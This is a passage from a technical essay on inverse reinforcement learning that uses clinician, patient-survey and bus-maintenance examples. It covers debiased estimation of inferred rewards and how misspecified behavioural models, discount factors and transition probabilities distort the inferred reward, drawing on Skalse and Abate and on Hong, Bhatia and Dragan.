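The numerator is the prediction error, and the denominator converts an error in probability into an error in log-odds. Here the average is $0.05/0.1275 = 0.39$, which raises the estimate to 2.13 and cuts its error from 0.46 to 0.07. If the classifier had predicted 87.5 per cent, the plug-in error would have been 0.25 and the corrected error 0.02. With only three severities, an analyst could count treatments at each, but the correction also works with a dozen patient characteristics, because it needs only an average over all the records.

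The formula comes from the target's *influence function*, which gives, for each possible record, the rate at which the target would change if the population contained slightly more records like it. *Semiparametric Efficiency Theory as Differential Calculus on a Space of Probability Distributions* (2026) compares the correction to the first-order term of a Taylor series. The derivative describes how an error in the nuisance functions moves the target, and the data give the size of that movement. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review, likens the correction to a step of Newton's method.

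For the value of a policy $\pi_1$ in a sequential problem, the corrected estimate has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1n \sum_{i} \hat V(s_{i,0})}_{\text{plug-in}} \;+\; \operatorname{avg}\!\left[\hat\rho(s)\Big(\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)} - 1\Big)\right] \;+\; \operatorname{avg}\!\left[\hat\rho(s)\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}\Big(\log \hat\pi(a\mid s) + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat Q(s,a)\Big)\right].$$

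The averages run over all recorded steps. $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ are estimated values under $\pi_1$, and $\hat\rho(s)$ is how often $\pi_1$ would visit state $s$, with later visits discounted, relative to how often $s$ appears in the records. The second part corrects errors in the log policy and is the sequential version of the correction above. The third part corrects errors in the value functions, and it would average to zero if $\hat Q$ satisfied the Bellman equation exactly. Researchers already used the third part to evaluate policies from records that include rewards. The second part is needed because the analyst has to infer the reward from behaviour.

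### How good the classifier has to be

The standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent trajectories shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A flexible classifier usually learns more slowly than that, so the bias of a plug-in estimate can eventually exceed its standard error. After the correction, the remaining error is roughly the square of the classifier's error, or the product of two nuisance errors. It therefore becomes negligible relative to the standard error if the classifier's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. This is a much weaker requirement than shrinking like $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 trajectories, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01.

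Learning one nuisance function quickly can sometimes make up for learning another slowly. For instance, the weights $\hat\rho$ can converge slowly if the value function estimates converge quickly. But the policy estimate must reach the $n^{-1/4}$ rate however well the other functions are estimated, because the log policy also serves as the reward.

The analyst must also avoid testing the classifier on the records used to fit it. The usual remedy is *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst splits the trajectories into, say, five groups, fits the nuisance functions on four, computes the correction on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) calls cross-fitting and first-order correction the two essential components of the approach.

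The theory also requires the agent to take every action in every state with a probability above some fixed minimum, which excludes an agent that never makes certain choices. The correction divides by $\hat\pi$, so one record of an action with an estimated probability of 0.001 can count a thousand times.

If these conditions hold, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, and no well-behaved method can have a smaller variance without further assumptions. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus tested this on simulated data with two continuous state variables and four actions, repeating each case 300 times.

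| Target | Records | Plug-in bias | Corrected bias | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Value after removing an action | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

For the fixed policy, the bias of the plug-in estimate grew with the sample size. At 10,000 records the bias was 1.7 times the estimate's standard deviation, so a 95 per cent interval centred on the estimate would contain the true value only about 60 per cent of the time. The correction removed most of this bias and hardly changed the variance.

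The test was easy in one respect, because the fitted policy was a logit of the same form as the one that generated the data. The correction therefore mostly had to handle errors in the value functions and the weights. The simulation also measured success against the log policy's own values, so we cannot learn anything from it about agents that are not softmax.

### Doctor visits and days off work

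Gilleskie (1998), in *A Dynamic Stochastic Model of Medical Care Use and Work Absence*, modelled what employed people do during a short illness. Each day, a person decides whether to see a doctor and whether to go to work, which makes four possible actions. Her data came from the 1987 National Medical Expenditure Survey. Using the public files, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus reconstructed a sample of men with 731 illnesses, close to her 726, lasting 5,356 days in total. They kept her actions and softmax choices but replaced her reward formula with flexible estimates.

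She asked, among other things, what would happen if patients could not see a doctor during the first three days of an illness, and found that visits would fall substantially. In the new estimates, discounted visits fall by about 0.22 per illness. At a discount factor of 0.95, the value of the patients' behaviour rises by 0.38 under the restriction (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.47).

The restriction may not be good for patients, because "value" here is the discounted sum of the rewards $r(s,a)$, which omits both the entropy bonus and the unobserved shocks. Suppose a patient sees a doctor on one day in ten. With the log policy as the reward, a visit has a reward of −2.30 and no visit has a reward of −0.11, so banning visits raises the average reward by 0.22. But in the economists' version of the model, this patient goes only when something the survey did not record, such as a bad night, makes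 the visit worthwhile. If we include these shocks, the ban makes him worse off by 0.11, and losing an option can never make a softmax agent better off when value includes the shocks or the entropy bonus.

The same method gives a still odder result for a 1993 study of contraception by V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. In a reconstructed sample of 2,104 couples, removing the option of sterilisation raises the value by 0.39 at a discount factor of 0.95. This measure leaves out many of the reasons that couples presumably had for choosing sterilisation. The estimated effect on births is more useful. It is close to zero, with intervals that include zero, because the model predicts that most of these couples would use temporary contraception instead.

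### The discount factor changes the reward

The choices alone do not determine how patient the agent is, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus assume a discount factor and repeat the analysis with other values. To report rewards for single actions, they also set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. The table gives the estimated rewards for the other three actions on the first day of an illness.

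| Action | $\gamma = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and see a doctor | −2.01 | −1.91 | −1.51 | −1.32 | −1.05 |
| Stay at home, no doctor | −0.41 | −0.34 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Stay at home and see a doctor | −2.62 | −2.45 | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |

The estimated reward for staying at home and seeing a doctor is −1.56 at a discount factor of 0.90, −1.09 at 0.95 and −0.40 at 0.99. The interval at 0.99 runs from −1.29 to 0.48, which includes zero, so at that discount factor we could not say that patients dislike this option.

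The estimated reward for staying at home without a doctor changes sign with $\gamma$. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.57 to −0.24 at $\gamma = 0$ and from 0.15 to 0.77 at $\gamma = 0.95$. An analyst could therefore report with equal confidence that sick men dislike staying at home or that they like it, depending on the value of $\gamma$.

The choices are the same in every column. At $\gamma = 0$ the reward is the average log-odds of staying at home against working. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the model also includes the value of later days, which is about 0.87 lower after a day at home. The reward for staying at home today must then be 0.46 to explain how often the men do so.

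A period in this model is one day, so even an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is very impatient and values a payoff a year away at 3 per cent of one today. No column is an obvious choice, and the confidence intervals do not reflect the uncertainty about which column is right. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) gives formulas for the local sensitivity of estimates and counterfactuals in models of this kind. The formulas describe small changes, so a table with several discount factors is probably more informative when the reward can change sign.

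By contrast, the estimated fall in visits hardly changes as $\gamma$ goes from 0.90 to 0.99, staying between 0.225 and 0.232. The difference in value is also fairly stable over this range, at 0.38 to 0.41, although it is only 0.21 at $\gamma = 0$.

### The clinician's model-implied reward

So far we have assumed that the agent is softmax. The clinician who errs one time in ten is not, and because we know her true reward, we can compare it with what the method estimates. Her decision about one patient does not affect the next, so if the reward for not treating is set to zero, the method estimates the reward for treating as the log-odds of treatment. The table also includes two colleagues who have the same true reward as her but different error rates.

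| Severity | True gain from treating | Model-implied, errs 1 in 5 | Errs 1 in 10 | Errs 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.39 | −2.20 | −4.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

The estimates have the right signs, because all three clinicians choose the better action more often than not. The magnitudes reflect the clinicians' error rates, not how much they care. The most careful clinician therefore appears to have the strongest preferences, and anyone comparing her with the least careful one would infer a large difference in preferences where there is none.

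An unknown noise level cannot explain this, because it only multiplies the reward by a constant, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. No constant turns −0.5, 0.5 and 3.5 into −2.20, 2.20 and 2.20. Treating a patient of severity 4 is worth seven times as much to the clinician as treating one of severity 1, but the method estimates that the two are worth the same. With 10,000 patients, a third at each severity, a 95 per cent interval for the estimated ratio would run from about 0.93 to 1.07.

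The flexible method also gets the reward's weight on side effects, $w$, wrong. Fitting a line through the model-implied rewards and computing $w$ from it gives 0.80 for clinic A, which sees the three severities equally often, and 1.68 for clinic B, which sees them in a 45/10/45 mix. The true value at both is 0.5. The logistic regression was closer at both clinics, with 0.65 and 1.46. The flexible method estimates the policy perfectly, but the rewards still don't lie on a straight line, so the best-fitting line still depends on the mix of patients.

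Even the ranking of two policies can be wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of patients have severity 0 and 20 per cent have each of the other two severities. By the clinician's values, treating everyone is better than treating nobody by 0.5 per patient. The method estimates this difference as −0.44, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.36 for 10,000 patients. The theorem about value differences does not help, because it shows only that all rewards in the softmax model's equivalence class agree on these differences, and the clinician's true reward is not in that class.

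Predictions about a restricted set of actions can also fail. Suppose she chooses between three drugs, using the best one 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, although the second is nearly as good as the first and the third is useless. If the best drug runs out, the softmax model predicts that she will use the other two equally often, but she would use the second nine times in ten. In her old records she used these two drugs only by mistake, and a trembler's mistakes don't show which of them she prefers.

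Economists face the same problem when unobserved shocks do not follow the extreme value distribution. According to *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019), researchers typically assume that distribution for computational convenience, but predicted choices may be particularly sensitive to the assumption because they depend on extreme shocks that do not appear in the data.

Measures of welfare can be more sensitive to modelling assumptions than predictions of behaviour are. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (Chen, 2025) varied a different assumption, about how unobserved variables evolve over time, in a model of demand for new cars in three European countries. The estimated response to prices changed by at most 15 per cent, but the estimated benefit to consumers from an extra 3,000-dollar subsidy for electric cars changed by up to 103 per cent.

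### What the confidence interval leaves out

Debiased estimation corrects for small errors in the estimated policy and value functions, but it cannot correct for a wrong behavioural model. The table lists the conclusions that each kind of error can invalidate.

| Error | Conclusions it can spoil | Does the interval allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance estimates are off, but improve fast enough | None in large samples | Yes |
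| Nuisance estimates improve too slowly | All | No |
| Wrong anchor | Normalised rewards, coefficients, predictions under new transition probabilities | No |
| Wrong discount factor | The same, and also value differences and predictions about fewer actions | No |
| Softmax agent with an unknown noise level | Absolute sizes, and comparisons between agents | No |
| Agent is not softmax | Sizes, coefficients, policy rankings and predictions about fewer actions | No |

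The estimated rewards had the correct signs in the clinician's case because she made one-off choices between two actions. In a sequential problem, her choice would depend on both current and future rewards, and the analyst would need the softmax model and a discount factor to separate the two. The sign of an estimated reward can then depend on the discount factor even if everyone is softmax, as in the example of the men who stayed at home.

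Moving an inferred reward to a new environment exposes it to most of these errors at once. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who drive on a test track and a computer that must then drive in a city. The analyst still has to choose a normalisation. Hao and colleagues show that solving the equations for both environments together removes the first-order effect of errors in the value function estimated on the track. But they assume that the experts are softmax, and call this the key assumption that lets them infer the reward. If the clinician were the expert, their method would give patients of severity 1 and severity 4 the same weight in the new hospital too.

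## How far can behaviour depart from the model before the reward is wrong?

The softmax model is wrong for the clinician who errs one time in ten, but with an unrestricted reward it still gave the correct sign at every severity. A regression with a single weight on side effects got a sign wrong at one of the two clinics. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out in general how far an agent may differ from the assumed model before the analyst draws a false conclusion. They suppose the analyst has unlimited data and so knows the agent's policy exactly, which means any error in the inferred reward comes from the assumed rule connecting reward to behaviour.

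### What counts as the right reward

As before, the analyst assumes a rule $f$, the agent in fact follows a rule $g$, and the analyst settles on a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. It would be hopeless to ask for $R_h = R^*$, because potential shaping changes a reward without changing behaviour. Skalse and Abate use two weaker standards:

- *Same optimal policies*: the policies that are best under $R_h$ are exactly those that are best under $R^*$.
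- *Same ordering*: $R_h$ and $R^*$ rank every pair of policies in the same way.

The second standard is stricter. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be converted into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

Write $R_1 \equiv R_2$ when two rewards agree by the chosen standard. Skalse and Abate call $f$ *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if the two rules differ and three conditions hold:

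1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce.

The first condition means that, whatever the agent's true reward, the analyst infers an equivalent one. The second excludes models that would fail even for an agent who fits them. The third guarantees that the analyst never observes a policy that the model rules out. This sense of "robust" is unrelated to robust standard errors, which leave the estimate itself unchanged.

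A short lemma shows that if $f$ meets the second condition, it is robust to misspecification with $g$ exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some $t$ that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. Robustness therefore requires the agent to behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for some reward equivalent to its own.

### Agents who usually take the best action

The table gives the results for the three common behavioural models.

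| Analyst assumes | Right optimal policies if the agent | Right ordering if the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | is exactly optimal and uses every optimal action | (never guaranteed) |
| Boltzmann | takes its best actions most often | is Boltzmann, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts like an entropy maximiser whose reward has the same optimal policies | maximises causal entropy, with any $\alpha$ |

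The most encouraging entry is the one for the Boltzmann model and optimal policies. The agent must give every action a nonzero probability and satisfy

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

The proof starts from the Boltzmann model, under which the agent's most frequent actions in a state are the ones with the highest $Q^*$ for $R_h$. By assumption, these actions also have the highest $Q^*$ for $R^*$. The two rewards therefore have the same best actions in every state, and the same optimal policies. Conversely, if the agent's most frequent action in even one state is not optimal for $R^*$, the analyst will mistake that action for the best one.

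The clinician meets the condition, which is why the signs in her case were correct. She would still meet it if she made the better choice only 51 per cent of the time, or if her error rate varied from one kind of patient to another. With five treatments, she could choose the best one for only 21 per cent of patients, provided she chose each of the others less often. But no single mistake can be as common as the best choice for any kind of patient. If she forgot to treat more than half of the patients of severity 1, the analyst would conclude that she thinks they are better off untreated.

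The analyst needs a much more accurate model of behaviour to get the ordering of policies right. Shaping and moving reward between next states do not affect a Boltzmann policy, and multiplying the reward by a number has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. By the lemma, the analyst is therefore sure to get the ordering right only for Boltzmann agents, whose $\beta$ can differ from the assumed value but must be the same in every state. Suppose a softmax doctor is twice as noisy at night. The analyst would conclude that she cares half as much about patients who arrive at night, and could then misrank two policies that trade night patients off against day patients. The clinician with a constant error rate is further from the Boltzmann model than this doctor, which is why the method ranked treating nobody above treating everyone.

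An analyst who assumes optimality has no margin. In Skalse and Abate's version, the analyst looks only at which actions the agent ever takes in each state and infers that those are the optimal ones. Our clinician sometimes treats and sometimes withholds treatment at every severity, so the analyst would conclude that she is indifferent about treating anyone. Even an optimal agent's behaviour would not reveal the ordering of policies, because with three severities and two actions there are only 27 patterns of best actions but infinitely many possible orderings.

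Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the agents for whom an analyst who assumes maximum causal entropy recovers the right optimal policies. In a one-step decision, the model coincides with Boltzmann rationality and has the same protection. Over several steps, the two models differ and that protection no longer carries over, so an analyst who assumes one can recover the wrong optimal policy for an agent who follows the other. In the earlier example, going left leads to one option and going right leads to two, and all three are worth 1. If the left-hand option is worth 1.2 instead, left is better, but an entropy maximiser with $\alpha = 1$ still goes right 62 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that right is better. If the left-hand option is worth 0.9, right is better and a Boltzmann agent with $\beta = 1$ goes right 52 per cent of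 the time, but an analyst who assumes maximum causal entropy would conclude that left is better.

### When the reward has only a few parameters

The guarantee for the Boltzmann model depends on letting the reward take any form. If the analyst restricts the gain from treating to the form $x - w$, no weight reproduces the clinician's policy, so the third condition fails. The analyst then gets only the closest fit, which at clinic B gave the gain from treating patients of severity 1 the wrong sign.

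Skalse and Abate argue that restricting the reward does not change the problem significantly. According to one of their theorems, robustness for the set of all rewards carries over to any subset on which the two rules still differ. The theorem is false as stated, because the third condition can hold for the full set and fail for the subset, as it does in the clinician example.

If the restricted model reproduces the policy exactly, the protection applies again. At a clinic that sees only severities 0 and 1, the regression fits perfectly, so the signs at those two severities must be correct. This guarantees only that the fitted $w$ lies between 0 and 1, since every weight in that range makes treatment the better choice at severity 1 and the worse choice at severity 0. An analyst with plenty of data can check whether the protection applies by comparing fitted and observed frequencies. At clinic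 B, these are far apart for patients of severity 1.

An analyst who only wants to know which action the agent thinks best is safer with an unrestricted reward. An unrestricted reward is not a single weight, so analysts who want one usually can't use this approach.

### A wrong discount factor

The analyst also has to assume a discount factor. Suppose a bus manager can overhaul an engine now to save 1,000 dollars one year from now. His annual discount factor is 0.90, so the saving is worth 900 dollars to him today. The overhaul costs him 890 dollars in money and trouble, which leaves a gain of 10 dollars. If he follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 0.1$ per dollar, he orders the overhaul 73 per cent of the time.

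An analyst knows about the saving and wants to infer the cost. She uses the correct value of $\beta$ but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. She therefore values the saving at 950 dollars and infers a cost of 940 dollars. With the manager's actual discount factor, an overhaul at that cost would lose 40 dollars, so the inferred reward implies that he should never order one.

The inference is more sensitive to errors in the discount factor when the sums are larger. If the saving were 100,000 dollars and the cost 89,990, his gain would still be 10, but an error of only 0.0002 in the discount factor would make it look like a loss of 10.

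Skalse and Abate prove a general version for any behavioural model whose policies stay the same under potential shaping, which includes all three in the table. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the model is not robust even by the weaker standard, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state. As in the example, this is because shaping adds an immediate penalty and a later bonus that cancel at only one discount factor. At any other, they leave a remainder proportional to their size, which can be arbitrarily large.

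The wrong discount factor can be harmless if the analyst uses it both to infer the reward and to plan. If she keeps it at 0.95 when she plans for the manager with her inferred reward, she will correctly recommend the overhaul, because under the Boltzmann model the best actions for $R_h$ at the assumed discount factor are always the agent's most frequent actions. But she could have made the same recommendation from his records without inferring a reward. The error causes harm when she later corrects the discount factor, or gives the reward to someone who uses a more accurate one.

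Analysts have little evidence about which discount factor to assume. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers typically choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and that it is often hard to tell which discount factor produced a given policy.

### Wrong transition probabilities

A mistake about the environment has similar consequences, whether the agent or the analyst makes it. Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate this with an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid. When the ground is slippery, a step to the right takes the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 for any of the three landings. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for a step to the right, so an agent that expects slippery ground will behave the same way under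 either.

On firm ground, where a step to the right always lands straight to the right, the first reward gives +1 for the step and the second gives −1. If the agent expects slippery ground and the analyst assumes it is firm, she cannot resolve this ambiguity by analysing the agent's policy more carefully. Almost every sensible behavioural model has this problem, because it depends on the reward only through its average over next states. The theorem again holds however small the error is, even if the transition probabilities differ for only one action in one state.

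In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected this to be less serious than it sounds. They had required exactly the same optimal policies, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ordering. To test this, they needed a way to measure how wrong a reward is.

### The distance between two rewards

The Euclidean distance between two rewards is a poor guide to how differently they would lead someone to act. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. A reward that gives a gain of 0.01 from treating is very close to one that gives a gain of −0.01, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

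Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance, which they developed with other colleagues. It has three steps.

1. Take all the rewards that differ from $R$ by potential shaping or by moving reward between next states, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters. Call the result $s(R)$. (If the length is zero, leave it as it is.)
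3. Compute half the Euclidean distance between the results for the two rewards:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac12\,\|s(R_1) - s(R_2)\|_2.$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. It is 0.5 when one reward makes all policies equally good and the other does not. Skalse and Abate write that nearly orthogonal rewards are also about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives 0.71.

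The distance limits how much an analyst can lose by trusting the wrong reward. If $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then choosing $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\, d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected total reward under $R_1$ and $U$ is a constant that depends on the environment. There is a matching lower bound on the worst case, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

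For the clinician's one-step decision, the distance depends only on the gains from treating at the three severities. The true gains are $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $3.5$.

| Inferred reward | Gains at severity 0, 1, 4 | All signs right? | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted softmax | −2.20, 2.20, 2.20 | yes | 0.37 |
| Regression at clinic A | −0.65, 0.35, 3.35 | yes | 0.03 |
| Regression at clinic B | −1.46, −0.46, 2.54 | no | 0.24 |

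The regression at clinic B gets a sign wrong but is still closer to the truth than the unrestricted reward, which gets every sign right. The regression's mistake loses only 0.5 in reward for each patient of severity 1, and it correctly makes severity 4 by far the most important. The unrestricted reward makes the three severities equally important, so it can misrank policies that trade off patients of different severities. Which is better depends on whether the analyst wants to find the best policy or compare imperfect ones.

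Skalse and Abate call a model *$\varepsilon$-robust* if the reward the analyst infers is always within a distance of $\varepsilon$ of the agent's. The other conditions are the same as before, except that "within $\varepsilon$" replaces "equivalent". For agents who err at a constant rate, we can calculate the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the Boltzmann model is $\varepsilon$-robust in one-step decisions. The worst case is an agent who cares almost exclusively about one kind of patient, because an analyst using the model infers that all kinds are equally important. The distance can approach 0.46 with three kinds of patient and 0.67 with 100, even though the optimal policy is correct in all these cases.

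The quantitative result for a wrong discount factor is as bad as the earlier one. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the models in the table are not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. The same is true for wrong transition probabilities. The 2023 guess that a small error would do little damage therefore does not hold for every reward, though it may well hold for most.

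### Small changes in a policy

An analyst might assume only that the agent's policy is close to the model's, without specifying the agent's rule. Skalse and Abate show that this is enough to infer the reward only if the model assigns very different policies to very different rewards. Otherwise, a small deviation in the policy could make one reward look like a very different one.

No continuous behavioural model has this property, and the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous. With $\beta = 1$, a clinician who gains 0.01 from treating a patient will treat 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who loses 0.01 will treat 49.75 per cent of the time. Their policies differ by only half a percentage point, even though their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1.

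Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not very worrying, since few agents have a reward so close to zero. Requiring the reward to have some minimum length does not help, because adding 1,000 to the payoff of both actions makes the reward longer without changing the policies. The analyst could impose the minimum after removing the parts of the reward that don't affect the policies, but that would exclude agents who are indifferent about everything.

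It would not rule out problems when the agent almost always makes the same choice. Suppose one clinician gains 5 from treating a type A patient and 10 from treating a type B patient, and a colleague has the values reversed. The first treats 99.3 per cent of type A patients and 99.995 per cent of type B, and the second does the reverse. Their policies are again within a percentage point of each other, but the distance between their rewards is 0.32. Analysts can therefore trust the sign of a preference inferred from lopsided choices, but they can trust its relative size only if the choices are not too lopsided.

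### A bound that shrinks with the model's error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful answer to a similar question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a parameter vector $\theta$, which the analyst estimates by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the estimate $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$, and the error in the behavioural model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's actual policy to the model's.

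The first result is negative. Suppose actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, for every reward and in every state, but whose true reward is far from the estimate. This person differs from the model only in very narrow ranges around the recorded actions. If the records contain an angle of 3.127 degrees, the person has a spike of extra probability at almost exactly 3.127 degrees. Each spike is so thin that it hardly affects the divergence, but every recorded action falls on one, and the spikes' heights can depend on $\theta$ in whatever way is needed to move the estimate away from the true reward.

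The theorem's lower bound on the squared error, half the largest squared distance between any two parameters, is too high. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, the largest squared distance is 1, but an estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of at most a quarter. A quarter is still a very large error, so the conclusion still holds.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because someone would have to design the biases around the dataset. For the positive result, they assume that both the model and the true policy are *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$, meaning that the log-probability of each action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some $c > 0$. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most $2/c$ times the average divergence in the states that the person visits.

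With unlimited data the argument takes one line. Let $D(\theta)$ be the average divergence from the person's policy to the model's policy with parameter $\theta$. Maximum likelihood picks the $\tilde\theta$ that minimises $D$, and the curvature means that $D$ rises at least quadratically on either side of the minimum:

$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; D(\theta^*) - D(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; D(\theta^*).$$

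This version needs the curvature only in the analyst's model, which helps in the clinician's case because her own policy does not change as $w$ moves from 0.2 to 0.9. Her policy therefore violates both the curvature condition on the true policy and a further assumption that only one $\theta^*$ best explains the data.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the analyst of her records fixes $\beta$ at 1 and allows weights from 0 to 2. The curvature is smallest for patients of severity 4, whom the model predicts she will almost always treat. There $c$ is 0.018, so $2/c$ is 113. At clinic A the average divergence is 0.15, so the bound on the squared error in $w$ is 17. But the squared error cannot exceed 4 when both weights are between 0 and 2, so the bound rules nothing out. The actual squared error is 0.02.

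At clinic B the average divergence is slightly smaller, at 0.13, but the squared error is more than forty times as large, at 0.93. Hong and colleagues conclude from their bound that refining the model will monotonically improve the inferred reward. This does not follow, because the error in the inferred reward can rise even as a more accurate model lowers the bound on it.

They also derive bounds for particular biases. If the person follows the entropy model with discount factor $\gamma^*$ and the analyst assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

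$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. A similar bound applies when the person misjudges the transition probabilities. Both are linear in the size of the mistake, but with two actions, $R_{\max} = 1$ and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the first comes to 4.4. For comparison, the divergence was only 0.57 for the severity-1 patients whom the regression at clinic B got so wrong.

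### Tests with simulated and human players

Because the bounds are loose, much of the optimistic case rests on experiments. Hong and colleagues first simulated players on three grids. Each player tries to avoid lava and reach a goal worth $\theta > 1$, but can settle for a waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some players underestimated that chance, and others discounted the future too heavily. The analyst estimated $\theta$ by assuming a softmax player with correct beliefs.

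The second set of simulations used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here $\theta$ was the horizontal position of the pad, and the researchers tried three positions. They simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines respond, and players who had not finished learning the game. Across both sets, the error in $\theta$ grew less than proportionally with the divergence between player and model, and no small divergence led to a large error.

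Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with a few discrete actions. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated its policy as the true human one. The analyst's model of the players mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the estimated position of the landing pad fell as the share of the human policy rose.

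The last result is weaker evidence than it may appear. At one end of the scale, the analyst's model is the human policy itself, so the error should vanish there if the data determine $\theta$. Beyond that, the experiment shows only that the error shrinks steadily as the model approaches the human policy. A real analyst improves a model by adding psychological biases one at a time and cannot mix in the human policy.

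In all of these tests the reward was also known except for a single number, so it could not contain the large cancelling amounts that made the bus manager's case fragile. The tests do show that several biases of a kind that people have did not produce the disasters that the worst-case theorems allow.

### How both results can be true

The bus manager's case fits both theories. The reward has one unknown parameter, the cost of the overhaul. An error of 0.05 in the discount factor shifts the inferred cost by 50 dollars, and an error of 0.01 shifts it by 10. Hong and colleagues would predict this linear relation, and the inferred cost of 940 dollars is within 6 per cent of the true 890. But the manager's decision depends on a gain of only 10 dollars, and the 50-dollar shift turns that gain into a loss. With his real discount factor, the true and inferred rewards rank all policies in opposite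 orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1.

Either measure can be appropriate, depending on how the inferred reward will be used. An error of 6 per cent is acceptable to someone who wants to know roughly how costly managers find overhauls, but not to someone who intends to let a computer schedule them. Hong and colleagues measured error in the parameters because a new environment may amplify small disagreements between rewards, and no one can bound performance without knowing that environment. A small error by their measure therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions.

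Skalse and Abate object that this measure can put opposite rewards close together, that real data rarely determine a single best reward, and that the curvature condition is opaque. Hong and colleagues concede part of this, describing a simple navigation problem that violates the condition and warning that relying on the bound where it fails could lead to a catastrophically bad inference without the user knowing it.

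The theories also differ in how many cases they cover. A single pair of rewards can keep a model from being robust in Skalse and Abate's sense, even if the analyst would do well with nearly all others. They suggest confining the analysis to a set of rewards that contains the true one with high probability. This is easy in the manager's case. If overhauls never save more than 1,000 dollars and he always gains or loses at least 10 dollars on each one, an error of less than 0.01 in the discount factor cannot reverse any of his preferences. But such limits are assumptions about the agent's values, and the analyst has to get them from a source other than the records.

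There is still little evidence on typical cases. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues with a range of models from behavioural psychology confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. These results fit both the hopeful view that improving the model helps and the pessimistic view that the errors can be large.

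### Experts who are nearly softmax

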